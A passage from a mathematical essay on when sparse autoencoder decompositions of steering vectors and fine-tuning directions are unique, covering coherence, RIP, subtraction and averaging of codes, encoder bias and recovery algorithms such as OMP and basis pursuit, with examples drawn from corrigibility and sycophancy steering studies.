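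The constant matters at this size, though, because the usual proof works only up to about k = 20 for 4,096 Gaussian atoms in 768 dimensions. The proof bounds the chance that any one set of 2k random atoms is dependent or nearly so, then multiplies that bound by the number of such sets. So even for a random dictionary, it doesn't cover the k = 40 that Nelson and colleagues used.

A trained dictionary is not random. Shi and colleagues stress that a recovery guarantee applies to a trained network only if someone checks that the network has the property the guarantee requires. This check involves searching over sets of atoms, as computing the spark does. Nelson and colleagues respond by testing only the combinations of atoms that their SAE uses, a weaker condition they call approximate RIP.

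Showing that a dictionary fails RIP can be much easier, since one bad set of atoms is enough. For a pair of atoms with cosine −0.82, the squared length ‖Dz‖² ranges from 0.18 to 1.82 times ‖z‖², so δ₂ is at least 0.82. Rescaling the dictionary does not lower this bound, because the range is already centred on 1. Larger sets do not lower it either, because δₛ never falls as s grows. The sparse code can still be unique, since uniqueness needs only δ₂ₖ < 1. But Levine quotes a theorem that minimising the sum of absolute coefficients finds the sparse code when δ₂ₖ is below 1/√2, about 0.71, and a dictionary with such a pair can't meet that condition even at k = 1. Like the coherence test, RIP is a worst-case condition, so a few overlapping atoms can make a dictionary fail it.

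### Typical codes

An auditor wants to know whether one direction has a unique decomposition, so the worst vector in the space may be irrelevant. Uniqueness is much easier to obtain for typical vectors than for every vector.

If four atoms lie in three dimensions, with no three in one plane through the origin, their spark is 4, so some two-atom codes are not unique. The weighted sums of d₁ and d₂ fill one plane, those of d₃ and d₄ fill another, and the two planes meet in a line. Only the sums on that line have a code in both pairs. If the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ are drawn at random from a continuous range, the sum falls on that line with probability zero.

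The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Let S be a support of k independent atoms. A different support T of the same size gives a second code only for vectors in both spans. If no such T has the same span as S, the vectors shared with each T form a lower-dimensional subspace of the span of S. There are only finitely many supports T, so almost every choice of coefficients on S gives a unique k-sparse code. For a dictionary with the maximum spark, this holds for every k below d, whereas uniqueness for all k-sparse codes is guaranteed only for k up to d/2. In the plane, this fails at k = 2 because any two of the atoms span the whole plane.

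"Almost every" again concerns exact equality. A version with a margin requires the atoms of a typical support to be far from linearly dependent, and they often are. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, ‖Dz‖² typically stays between about 0.46 and 1.75 times ‖z‖². The RIP proof breaks down at k = 40 because it must also cover very rare sets of atoms that do much worse. Joel Tropp proved in 2008 that the dictionary itself need not be random. If its coherence is below a constant divided by log m, and its atoms cover the space evenly, then a randomly chosen support of up to a constant times d/log m atoms is very likely to be far from dependent in this sense. This condition on μ is far weaker than the worst-case test, which requires μ to be below 1/(2k − 1).

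These results are of limited use for real directions for two reasons. First, a cosine of −0.82 is probably still too large in magnitude for Tropp's condition, although an auditor could remove the few atoms that violate it and apply the result to the rest. Second, the theorem assumes that the support is random, but some features tend to occur together in text, and those features may also have similar atoms. For example, "Paris" and "France" are more likely to share a support than two features drawn at random, and their atoms are more likely to be similar.

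### Non-negative coefficients

Standard SAEs use non-negative coefficients, which rules out some ambiguities. If z and z′ are non-negative k-sparse codes for the same vector, then z − z′ has at most k positive entries, which come from z, and at most k negative entries, which come from z′. A second code therefore requires a linear dependence among the atoms with at most k positive and k negative weights. If coefficients could have either sign, any linear dependence with at most 2k nonzero weights would be enough.

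In the plane, the three atoms satisfy only one linear relation, up to scaling, and it gives them all the same weight. If a vector has two different non-negative codes, their weights therefore differ by the same amount on every atom, so one of the codes must use all three. This means no vector has two different non-negative codes of one or two atoms, even though signed codes are unique only at k = 1.

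Opposite atoms, d and −d, are a more important case, because Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite pairs. With signed coefficients, one-atom codes are ambiguous because 1 × d equals −1 × (−d). With non-negative coefficients, the only one-atom code for d is d itself. Adding equal amounts of both atoms leaves the sum unchanged, so two-atom codes are not unique, but the sparsest code is. The mutual coherence, which is 1 for such a pair, therefore overstates the ambiguity of the non-negative codes that a standard SAE produces.

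Non-negativity doesn't help when the weights in a relation are balanced. Suppose a dictionary has atoms for formal French, casual German, formal German and casual French, and each is the scaled sum of two parts from a set of four perpendicular directions: formal, casual, French and German. Then

formal French + casual German = formal German + casual French

Both sides are non-negative two-atom codes for one vector, and no rule about signs can choose between them.

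Under stronger conditions, a sufficiently sparse non-negative code is the *only* non-negative code for its vector, sparse or otherwise. Alfred Bruckstein, Michael Elad and Michael Zibulevsky showed this in 2008 for dictionaries whose atoms all lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. The atoms in the plane fail this condition, as does any dictionary with an opposite pair. The plane atoms' codes for v, (2 + t, 1 + t, t), are non-negative for every t ≥ 0, so only sparsity singles out one of them.

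For steering and fine-tuning directions, the larger question is whether the true coefficients are non-negative. If training increased flattery and reduced caution in the three-atom example, the non-negative code is still unique, but it wrongly includes medicine in what changed.

### Coherence in trained dictionaries

Computing μ takes one matrix multiplication and a search for the largest off-diagonal entry. Even with 65,536 atoms, there are only about 2.1 billion pairs to compare. But researchers who examine dictionaries have tended to report related quantities instead, which can't always replace μ in the theorems.

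Some of the evidence is qualitative. Near-opposite atoms like those Nelson and colleagues describe put μ close to 1, where the worst-case guarantee covers k = 1 at most. K-SVD, a classical algorithm that alternates between finding sparse codes and updating atoms, has the same problem as sparse autoencoders. Valentin and colleagues scaled it up and ran it on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They found that it produces highly coherent dictionaries by default and had to modify it to counter this.

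*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) includes coherence among its SAE metrics but defines it as the largest signed cosine. A pair at −0.82 would not affect this score as long as some other pair had a positive cosine. The three atoms in the plane would score −0.5, which is better than the 0 that perpendicular atoms score. The signed score is a reasonable warning for non-negative codes, where opposite atoms do less harm, but it cannot be used in the bound for signed codes.

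Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, studied an SAE with 65,536 atoms and k = 20 at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. That sparsity is below the ceiling of 24 in the table, so a dictionary of this shape could in principle pass the coherence test if its atoms were spread well enough. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE with penalties of different strengths on the squared cosines between atoms. The total of squared cosines was highest without a penalty and fell steadily as the penalty grew, so they conclude that atoms do not become nearly perpendicular on their own. This total does not show the largest cosine between any two atoms, which the coherence test depends on.

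Their "self-coherence", however, is the mean squared cosine over all pairs. For a dictionary of this shape, it can't be below about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and two identical atoms would raise it by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a low mean is compatible with μ = 1. Levine lists as a related open problem whether, in a toy network, penalising the average squared cosine also lowers the maximum.

The penalty did not significantly change accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, which suggests that some overlap between atoms can be avoided with little loss of accuracy. But Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model around the SAE so that its activations could adapt to the new atoms. An auditor can't do this without changing the model being audited.

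*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) measured the Babel function on SAEs for four vision models, with 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. It compared standard SAEs with one that selects atoms one at a time, subtracting what each atom explains before selecting the next. Across the whole dictionary, the standard SAEs had lower scores, meaning their atoms were better separated. Among atoms active on the same input, the step-by-step SAE had lower scores, because the standard encoders often activated interfering atoms together. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* describes the opposite pattern for the step-by-step method on the same four models, with low scores for the whole dictionary and higher scores for the atoms in use. But it also calls the same dictionaries "globally coherent", which would mean high scores, so its wording is inconsistent.

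If *From Flat to Hierarchical* is right about standard SAEs, their supports are worse than random supports from the same dictionary, and average-case theorems give too favourable a picture of their codes. An auditor can check this directly by computing the cosines among the atoms in the decomposition, and between those atoms and their nearest neighbours outside it. Large cosines would show which atoms a second code could most easily replace, though they would not prove that such a code exists.

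## What subtraction and averaging do to sparsity and sign

The uniqueness conditions apply to vectors that have k-sparse codes. SAEs are trained to produce such codes for activations, but a steering vector or a fine-tuning direction is an average of differences between activations. Subtraction can double the number of atoms and makes some coefficients negative, and averaging can multiply the number of atoms many times over.

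### Subtracting two activations

Suppose two activations have exact non-negative codes with at most k atoms each, so that a₊ = Dz₊ + b and a₋ = Dz₋ + b. The offset b cancels when we subtract:

a₊ − a₋ = D(z₊ − z₋)

The code z₊ − z₋ has a non-zero entry for every atom that either activation uses, except those that both use at exactly the same strength, so it can have up to 2k non-zero entries. Uniqueness for all such codes requires spark(D) > 4k. At k = 40, the spark must exceed 160, compared with 80 for a single activation. A random dictionary in 768 dimensions has a spark of 769, so it still passes. The coherence test now requires μ below 1/159 instead of 1/79, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions already fails the 1/79 limit. For a dictionary of that size, the test can guarantee uniqueness only for codes with at most 15 atoms, which covers every difference only if each activation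 uses at most seven.

Knowing that the activations have non-negative codes also helps less after subtraction. The linear relation between two codes of the form z₊ − z₋ can have up to 2k weights of each sign instead of k, which allows many more relations to produce a second code.

However, 2k is the worst case. The activations for two prompts that differ only in their last letter probably share most of their atoms. If they share 35 of 40 at identical strengths, the difference uses 10 atoms and is sparser than either activation. If the shared strengths differ slightly, which is more realistic, it uses 45 atoms, 35 of them with small coefficients.

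### Averaging over many pairs

In the average over many prompt pairs, the coefficient of atom j is

z̄ⱼ = (mean of zⱼ on the positive prompts) − (mean of zⱼ on the negative prompts)

An atom drops out only if its two means are equal, so the support can be as large as the union of the supports of all the activations. With 340 pairs and k = 40, that union could include up to 27,200 atoms, far more than the 4,096 in the dictionary.

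To see how fast the support grows, suppose each activation uses 40 of the 4,096 atoms, chosen at random, with strengths near 1 but never exactly equal. These atoms are unrelated to the behaviour, so their contributions should average out.

| Pairs averaged | Expected number of atoms with non-zero coefficients | Typical length of their sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 455 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 795 | 2.7 |
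| 50 | 2,561 | 1.3 |
| 340 | 4,091 | 0.5 |

In 768 dimensions, no dictionary can guarantee uniqueness for all codes of more than 384 atoms, and averaging six pairs is enough to exceed that limit. By eleven pairs, the average of the codes has more than 768 atoms. But any 768 linearly independent atoms span the whole space, so every vector has a code with at most 768 atoms. A search for the sparsest code would therefore return something other than the true average, even though every individual code was sparse and correct.

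The last column is more encouraging. If we add one atom that represents the behaviour and rises by 1 in every pair, its coefficient in the average stays at 1, while a typical irrelevant coefficient is below 0.01 after 340 pairs. The average is then close to a sparse vector, though not sparse itself, and the behaviour atom is easy to spot. However, the irrelevant atoms together still add a vector about half as long as the behaviour atom after 340 pairs, and longer than the behaviour atom after only 50.

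So cancellation keeps an average nearly sparse when only a few atoms have different mean activations on the two sets of prompts. Good prompt design helps the other atoms cancel. Mayne and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the corrigible answer, so an atom for "the answer is A" appears in every difference, but its sign varies. Over the 290 pairs they used to build their vector, its average coefficient would typically shrink to about 6% of its strength in a single difference.

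Cancellation doesn't help if the behaviour itself uses different atoms in different contexts. SAEs often split a concept among several narrower atoms, which researchers call feature splitting. In the extreme case, accepting correction would use a different atom in each of 340 pairs, and each atom would have a coefficient of 1/340 in the average. If those atoms were perpendicular, ten of them would capture only 3% of the vector's squared length. Similarly, a fine-tuning change that uses the same few atoms on every text stays sparse in the average, but one that uses different atoms on different texts is spread over many atoms.

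In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) measured this growth on a small scale, training 16-atom SAEs on activation differences from two open models. A single difference used four atoms on average. The mean difference, rescaled to the typical length of a single difference, used 9 to 14, and the SAEs reconstructed it with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Some growth was unavoidable because these SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, so averaging codes never cancels an atom. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition is not unique, but they attribute this to the dictionary, which depends on the random seed, the data and the number of atoms. For a given dictionary, the code is almost certainly unique, because 16 atoms in thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to be linearly dependent.

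### A steering vector and a zero vector with the same top atoms

The simplest way to decompose a steering vector is to pass it through an SAE encoder as if it were an activation. By 2024 researchers had tried this with mixed results. Some of the top atoms looked irrelevant, and the rebuilt vectors often steered worse than the originals. In an early study of why this happens, Mayne and colleagues took a corrigibility vector from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B at layer 14, where steering worked best. Their SAE, from the public Gemma Scope collection, had 16,384 atoms, of which about 173 are active on a typical activation.

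The encoder computes f(x) = σ(Wx + c), where c is a learned bias and σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. As a control, they also encoded a vector of zeros. It contains no features, so its correct coefficients are all zero, and any atom that becomes active does so because of the bias. These were the five most active atoms for the corrigibility vector:

| Atom | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
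| --- | --- | --- |
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Atoms 4888 and 15603 also ranked first and second for the vectors of six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. An auditor who trusted the encoder would report the same two leading features for all seven behaviours, and also for an input that represents no behaviour.

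Part of the problem is that steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so Wv is small and the bias dominates. But lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because activations also contain default components, which are present whatever the text. For example, activations on random text are, on average, strongly negative along atom 4888. Training gave the encoder a large positive bias for this atom, which brings the total back to around zero. The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes this default component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

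Stretching the vector cannot restore the default component, and it makes the problem worse for atom 4888. The corrigibility vector itself adds about 6 to this atom's activation (95.04 − 89.06, the difference between the two columns), so a vector ten times as long would add about 60 and raise the activation to about 149.

Dropping the encoder and fitting the dictionary coefficients directly avoids the bias. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a compromise that starts from the SAE's reconstruction and optimises it for sparsity and task performance. This gives cleaner reconstructions, but the coefficients then depend partly on behaviour, and many different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

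### Less of one concept, reported as more of another

If activations are non-negative sums of atoms, subtracting the activations on negative prompts from those on positive prompts gives a negative coefficient to every atom that is more active on the negative prompts. Standard SAEs can't produce negative coefficients, although some newer designs, such as AbsTopK, can. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the atoms active on either kind of corrigibility prompt were more active on the negative ones. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because random noise would also make about half of the atoms more active on the negative prompts.

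They also looked at the 100 atoms with the largest average differences, where noise should matter less. For corrigibility, 58 of these had negative coefficients, and across seven behaviours the number ranged from 44 to 58, so negative coefficients are common among the large ones. Testing whether the steering effect depends on them would require removing those atoms from the vector and steering again.

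An encoder that can't return a negative coefficient may return a positive one for a different atom. In the corrigibility data, atom 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so its coefficient should be negative. The encoder returned 0.00 for it and instead activated atom 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The cosine between the two atoms is −0.82, so a vector that points away from 14004 points largely towards 3517.

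To see how good the substitute is, write p for atom 14004 and q for atom 3517, and suppose the true contribution is −p. The best multiple of q has the coefficient (−p)·q = 0.82. The squared length of what remains is

‖−p − 0.82q‖² = 1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33

so the residual has length 0.57. The wrong atom, with the wrong sign, accounts for two thirds of the squared length. If p stood for stubbornness and q for eagerness to please, an auditor would report more eagerness to please when the prompts had differed only in stubbornness.

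With signed coefficients, −p fits the vector exactly and 0.82q does not, so the fit alone is evidence for the correct answer. In a decomposition with hundreds of atoms, though, other atoms can absorb some of the residual, and what remains may be no larger than the errors elsewhere. The evidence against atom 3517 then has to come from the prompts, where it was hardly ever active.

Mayne and colleagues also suggest that both readings may be valid, depending on the activation the vector is added to. If that activation contains p at strength 1, adding −p removes it, and "less p" is the right description. If it contains no p, there is nothing to remove. In that case, 0.82q is the closest match to the result among non-negative multiples of the two atoms, so "more q" is the better description. They leave open whether the model behaves differently in the two cases. If it does, an interpretation based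 on one set of prompts may be wrong for activations of another kind.

### Subtracting codes instead of activations

Mayne and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to encode the two activations separately and subtract the codes:

Δz = f(a₊) − f(a₋), averaged over all pairs

The encoder now sees only ordinary activations, with their usual length and default components, and negative coefficients arise naturally from the subtraction.

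This also relaxes the uniqueness condition. Each activation needs a unique k-sparse code, which a spark above 2k guarantees, whereas decomposing the difference directly needs a spark above 4k. The condition is weaker because the activations contain information that their difference loses. In the example of three atoms at 120° in a plane, the vector v = (3/2, √3/2) had the codes (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), among others. If the positive activation is 2d₁ + d₂ and the negative one is zero, subtracting codes gives (2, 1, 0). If the positive activation is d₁ and the negative one is d₃, it gives (1, 0, −1). The difference between the activations is v in both cases, so no method that uses only v can distinguish them. The remedy therefore can't be applied directly to a steering vector learned by gradient descent, which isn't computed from pairs of activations.

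The cost is a second reconstruction error. If the SAE leaves errors e₊ and e₋ on the two activations, then

a₊ − a₋ = DΔz + (e₊ − e₋)

If the two errors are equally long, their combined error can be up to twice as long as either one, or √2 times as long if they are unrelated. The more serious problem is that the difference is much shorter than the activations. Suppose the activations have length 100, each error has length 20, and the difference has length 10. Two unrelated errors then combine to about 28, nearly three times the length of the difference. Averaging over 290 pairs would reduce this to about 1.7. But if the SAE consistently misses something that is present on the positive prompts and absent from the negative ones, averaging won't remove that part of the error.

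The 2024 study did not try the remedy, but it said that success would require the vector rebuilt from the code differences to have the same properties as the original steering vector.

### Later tests

Some early evidence suggests that the two routes can agree. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a forum post, describes a refusal direction in the small model Phi-3 Mini. Subtracting average codes gave the same top two atoms as gradient pursuit, an algorithm that fits atoms to the direction itself. Two methods that use different information should agree if the short code is correct. But the post also reports that in Gemma and Gemma 2, no sparse combination of atoms reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

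Researchers have since used code differences mainly to build better steering vectors. *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (2025) builds them from contrasting prompts on Gemma 2 models and reports that they can strengthen or suppress a behaviour. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the differences on Gemma 2 2B had a few large coefficients and a long tail of small ones, as averaging should produce when only a few atoms matter. But some of the large coefficients were irrelevant. Atoms active on a wide range of text tended to dominate, so the team removed every atom active more than 1% of the time. Even after this, the largest coefficient for "praise" belonged to an atom for sentence starters and transitional phrases.

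They eventually dropped the negative coefficients, which often made steering worse. They found that the atoms with positive coefficients formed a coherent group, while those with negative coefficients were miscellaneous and depended heavily on the choice of contrasting examples. For a vector meant to produce conspiracy theories, one of the six most negative atoms represented descriptions of weather, and one of the ten contrasting examples was a sentence forecasting rain. The coefficient correctly describes the difference between the two sets of text, but it gives no useful information about conspiracy theories.

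On the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the method of Soo and colleagues averaged 0.47 on a score that multiplies behaviour by coherence, against 0.22 for ordinary steering vectors. On the 9-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.40 and 0.27. The method filters the code and then computes a new vector designed to produce the remaining features, so its higher scores don't show that code differences explain the ordinary vectors. Much of the gain may come from how the new vector is computed, since applying the same step to a single hand-picked atom scored 0.37 on the smaller model and 0.35 on the larger one.

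Small samples make the long tail worse. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computed code differences from only 50 prompt pairs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It kept every atom with a positive average difference, however small, and used a language model to judge each atom's relevance from its description. More than 93.6% of the atoms were judged irrelevant, and the set included only 42.2% of all the atoms judged relevant. Descriptions can mislead, and a count gives a tiny coefficient the same weight as a large one, so noise may make up a much smaller share of the vector's length. Still, an auditor with 50 pairs can't treat the support as a list of what changed. The model showed corrigible behaviour in 88% of replies without steering and 86% with the ordinary vector. Subtracting the irrelevant atoms and adding the missing relevant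 ones raised this to 98%, again by changing the vector.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Liu, Wang and Zou built signed sums of atoms for three tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, with a plus sign for atoms more active on the positive prompts and a minus sign for the others. When they chose the atoms with the largest mean differences, the sums steered better than ordinary steering vectors in five of the six combinations of model and task. As written, though, their formula weights each atom by its mean activation instead of the difference in means. An atom that averages 5 on the positive prompts and 4 on the negative ones gets a weight of 5, whereas Mayne and colleagues' remedy would give it a weight of 1.

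Liu and colleagues also varied the number of atoms from 100 to 1,500. Steering generally improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, so the lower-ranked atoms add little. In another test on Gemma, they kept the 50 top-ranked atoms and drew 50 more at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 random draws steered better than the 100 top-ranked atoms. With that many draws, a few would probably do better by luck, so this is weak evidence that the ranking is wrong. But it shows that quite different sets of atoms can steer about equally well, so good steering cannot confirm that a particular set is the right decomposition.

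## Finding the decomposition, and how errors carry into it

An auditor who has a direction v and a dictionary D has to find a short code for v. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms has roughly 10⁶⁶ subsets of size 20, so practical algorithms can try only a tiny fraction of the possible supports. When several codes fit v about equally well, the choice of algorithm can determine which one the auditor reports.

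### Choosing atoms one at a time

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) adds one atom per round:

1. Set the residual r equal to v, and start with an empty support.
2. Compute the dot product of r with every atom, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the support.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the atoms in the support by least squares, so that their sum comes as close to v as possible.
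4. Set r to v minus this sum. Stop if the support has k atoms or r is short enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

The refit leaves r perpendicular to every atom already in the support, so OMP never picks the same atom twice. Plain matching pursuit skips the refit and only adds r·dⱼ to the coefficient of the selected atom dⱼ. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proves that each round still reduces ‖r‖² by (r·dⱼ)². But r is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest atom, so the earlier coefficients may no longer give the best fit.

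Gradient pursuit is a compromise that runs well on GPUs. Lewis Smith explains the method in a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It moves the coefficients of the chosen atoms one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, instead of fully refitting them. The dot products from step 2 already give that direction, so the step takes little extra computation. Smith's code also resets negative coefficients to zero. This suits activations, but an auditor who decomposes a difference between activations should remove the restriction.

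OMP faces a tie at every step when it decomposes v = (3/2, √3/2), the vector in the plane with three two-atom codes. The dot products of v with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so OMP may start with d₁ or d₃. If it starts with d₁, the other two atoms tie in the next round, at 0.75 and −0.75. OMP can return any of the three codes, depending on how the software breaks ties. With a measured direction, the ties would not be exact, and small measurement errors would determine which code OMP returns.

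### Minimising the sum of absolute coefficients

Basis pursuit looks for the code with the smallest absolute sum instead of the fewest atoms:

minimise |z₁| + … + |z_m| subject to Dz = v

This sum is the ℓ1 norm of z, written ‖z‖₁. The problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) notes that experiments suggest basis pursuit is the more powerful method, while OMP is simpler and faster.

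OMP and basis pursuit can disagree, because OMP never reconsiders an atom it has chosen. Suppose d₁, d₂ and d₃ are unit atoms along the axes of a three-dimensional space, d₄ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) is a fourth atom, and v = d₁ + d₂. The dot product of v with d₄ is 1.2, against 1 for d₁ and for d₂, so OMP starts with d₄. It then adds d₃ to cancel the third coordinate, and finishes with v ≈ 1.67d₄ − 0.88d₃. This decomposition is exact and also has two atoms, but the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 2.55. Basis pursuit returns d₁ + d₂, for which the sum is 2. An auditor who ran only one of the algorithms would not learn that the other decomposition exists.

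The requirement Dz = v is too strict for measured directions. Tropp proves that the vectors that can be written exactly with fewer than d atoms take up zero volume in a d-dimensional space. Exact basis pursuit therefore returns d atoms for a typical measured direction, and d is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. In practice, people allow an error of up to ε, or minimise ½‖v − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ for some penalty λ. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients (by exactly λ each if the atoms are perpendicular), so it makes sense to use it only to select the atoms, then refit their coefficients by least squares.

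### Checking a single support

Tropp found one condition under which both algorithms succeed. Let S be a support of k independent atoms. For each atom dⱼ outside S, let cⱼ be the list of least-squares coefficients that bring a sum of the atoms in S as close as possible to dⱼ. The exact recovery condition is

‖cⱼ‖₁ < 1 for every atom dⱼ outside S

The best least-squares approximation of each atom outside S by the atoms in S must have coefficients whose absolute values add up to less than 1. If this condition holds, OMP and basis pursuit both recover the decomposition of every weighted sum of the atoms in S.

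The proof for OMP takes a few lines. Suppose every atom chosen so far belongs to S. Then the residual r is itself a sum of atoms in S, so only the part of dⱼ that those atoms can imitate affects dⱼ·r. Hence

|dⱼ·r| = |Σ cⱼᵢ (dᵢ·r)| ≤ ‖cⱼ‖₁ × max |dᵢ·r| < max |dᵢ·r|

where i runs over S. Some atom in S always has a larger dot product with r than any outside atom has, so OMP chooses from S again. After k rounds it has chosen all of S.

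Basis pursuit recovers the code on S because that code has a smaller sum of absolute coefficients than any other exact code for v. In any other exact code, we can replace each outside atom dⱼ with its imitation, the sum of atoms in S with coefficients cⱼ. The result still equals v because v lies in the span of S, and each replacement lowers the sum of absolute coefficients because ‖cⱼ‖₁ is below 1.

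This condition is much easier to use than the guarantees for whole dictionaries. Checking RIP or computing the spark requires searching over a huge number of atom sets, whereas here the auditor already has one support and needs only a k × m table of least-squares coefficients. The condition can also hold for a support when the whole dictionary has almost no guarantee. In a dictionary of 16,384 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.12, so the coherence test covers only codes of up to four atoms, but a random support of 35 atoms usually meets the exact recovery condition.

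The check is harder to pass with a trained dictionary. Suppose the support has 20 atoms and one of them has a cosine of −0.82 with an atom outside. That pair alone uses 0.82 of the allowed total of 1, which leaves 0.18 for the outside atom's other 19 coefficients. Even if these are only as large as the cosines between random vectors, their absolute values add up to about 0.32, so the check fails. When the signs of the code are known, a weaker condition is enough for basis pursuit: |Σ cⱼᵢ sign(zᵢ)| < 1 for every outside atom. Terms of opposite sign can then cancel, and the 19 small ones typically contribute less than 0.1 in total, so the same support would probably pass.

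A code can be correct even when the check fails. In the example with d₄, the support {d₁, d₂} fails with a sum of 1.2, but basis pursuit still finds it. Tropp proves a partial converse for OMP. If all k-atom codes are unique but the condition fails for S, then OMP picks a wrong atom in its first step for at least one vector built from S. OMP may still succeed on the auditor's vector.

A passed check certifies that the code does not depend on which of the two algorithms the auditor ran, or on how the software broke ties. It also certifies that every other exact code has a larger absolute sum. It does not certify that every other code uses more atoms. Tropp's summary of the theorem includes the claim that the sparsest code is unique, but his argument for uniqueness requires the condition to hold for *every* support of k atoms. For one support, the claim can fail. Take d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0,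 1, 0), a = (0.45, 0.45, 0.77) and b = (0.45, 0.45, −0.77). The support {d₁, d₂} passes, because the sum for both a and b is 0.9. Yet

0.9d₁ + 0.9d₂ = a + b

so the vector has two different two-atom codes. With three perpendicular atoms instead of two, the same construction gives a two-atom code for a vector whose three-atom code passes the check. An auditor who wants to rule out equally short explanations needs the spark, or one of the bounds on it, as well.

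The check also takes the dictionary as given, so it does not test whether another training run would produce the same atoms or whether the model uses them.

### One pass through an encoder

An SAE encoder does no search. Each coefficient comes from one dot product, and no step subtracts what the other atoms already explain. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, meaning that training pays once for a function that then gives quick approximate answers to every later problem. The cost is the amortisation gap. For codes of at most k atoms, it is

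gap = average over x of ( ‖x − Df(x)‖² − min ‖x − Dz‖² )

where f(x) is the encoder's code, the minimum is over all k-sparse codes z, and x is the activation after subtracting the SAE's offset. The gap is zero only if the encoder finds a best code for practically every activation.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no one-pass encoder of this kind can recover every k-sparse code when atoms outnumber dimensions. For non-negative codes with k of at least 2, this follows from a limit on rank. Before the threshold, the encoder's output for x = Dz is Gz plus a bias, where G = WD. Whenever atom i is active, the encoder's i-th output must equal zᵢ, however strongly another atom j is active. This requires Gᵢᵢ = 1 and Gᵢⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j, so G would have to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W and D each have rank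 at most d, so G does too, and d is smaller than m.

This is a worst-case result. *Compute Optimal Inference* contrasts it with earlier theorems in which a single pass recovers the right support with high probability, provided that the codes come from a suitable distribution and the encoder is close to the dictionary. A trained encoder may therefore work well on ordinary activations but badly on a steering vector, which is unlike its training data. Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training their SAE on the steering vectors themselves, without centring the data or adding a decoder offset.

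The size of the gap on ordinary activations is less clear. Smith kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit to compute new codes. He called this inference-time optimisation. He then replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how much of its ability to predict text remained. At the same number of active atoms, gradient pursuit generally did significantly better than the encoders. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the gain did not come from the algorithm alone. In one comparison, the dictionary from an SAE trained with 99 active atoms per input performed best, even when gradient pursuit used far fewer.

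Valentin and colleagues give some reason to think the simple encoder is good enough for training. Their version of K-SVD uses matching pursuit to compute codes, and its dictionaries scored about as well as SAE dictionaries on six benchmark measures. They conclude that SAEs already find strong solutions. But two methods with similar average scores can still give different codes for the same vector. Whether a better encoder makes dictionaries from different training runs agree more is a separate question.

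Smith compared the activations that the encoder and gradient pursuit gave for one feature he examined closely, in an SAE with about 40 active atoms. The two were highly correlated when the feature was strongly present but barely correlated when it was weak. The small coefficients in a decomposition may therefore depend more on the algorithm than on the vector, so an auditor should be cautious about interpreting them.

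A better fit also doesn't guarantee that the decomposition uses features the network can access. Smith reports that Anthropic's researchers preferred SAEs to stronger dictionary learning methods because a network probably can't run an iterative search to compute its own features, so a powerful search might find "features" that the network cannot access. Smith considers this less of a danger when the dictionary comes from an SAE, and the few features he inspected by hand looked equally interpretable under both methods. The concern remains for individual coefficients, since even with a good dictionary, a search can assign coefficients that the network would never compute.

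### How an imperfect fit widens the choice

Decompositions of measured directions always leave a residual, so the auditor needs to know how different two equally good codes can be. Suppose z and z′ are k-sparse and both fit v within ε:

‖v − Dz‖ ≤ ε and ‖v − Dz′‖ ≤ ε

By the triangle inequality, their sums are at most 2ε apart, so ‖D(z − z′)‖ ≤ 2ε. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the dictionary satisfies RIP at order 2k with constant δ, then ‖D(z − z′)‖ is at least √(1 − δ)‖z − z′‖. Combining the two gives

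‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

When ε is zero, the codes must be identical, which is the uniqueness result for exact codes. As ε grows, the bound on how far apart the codes can be grows in proportion.

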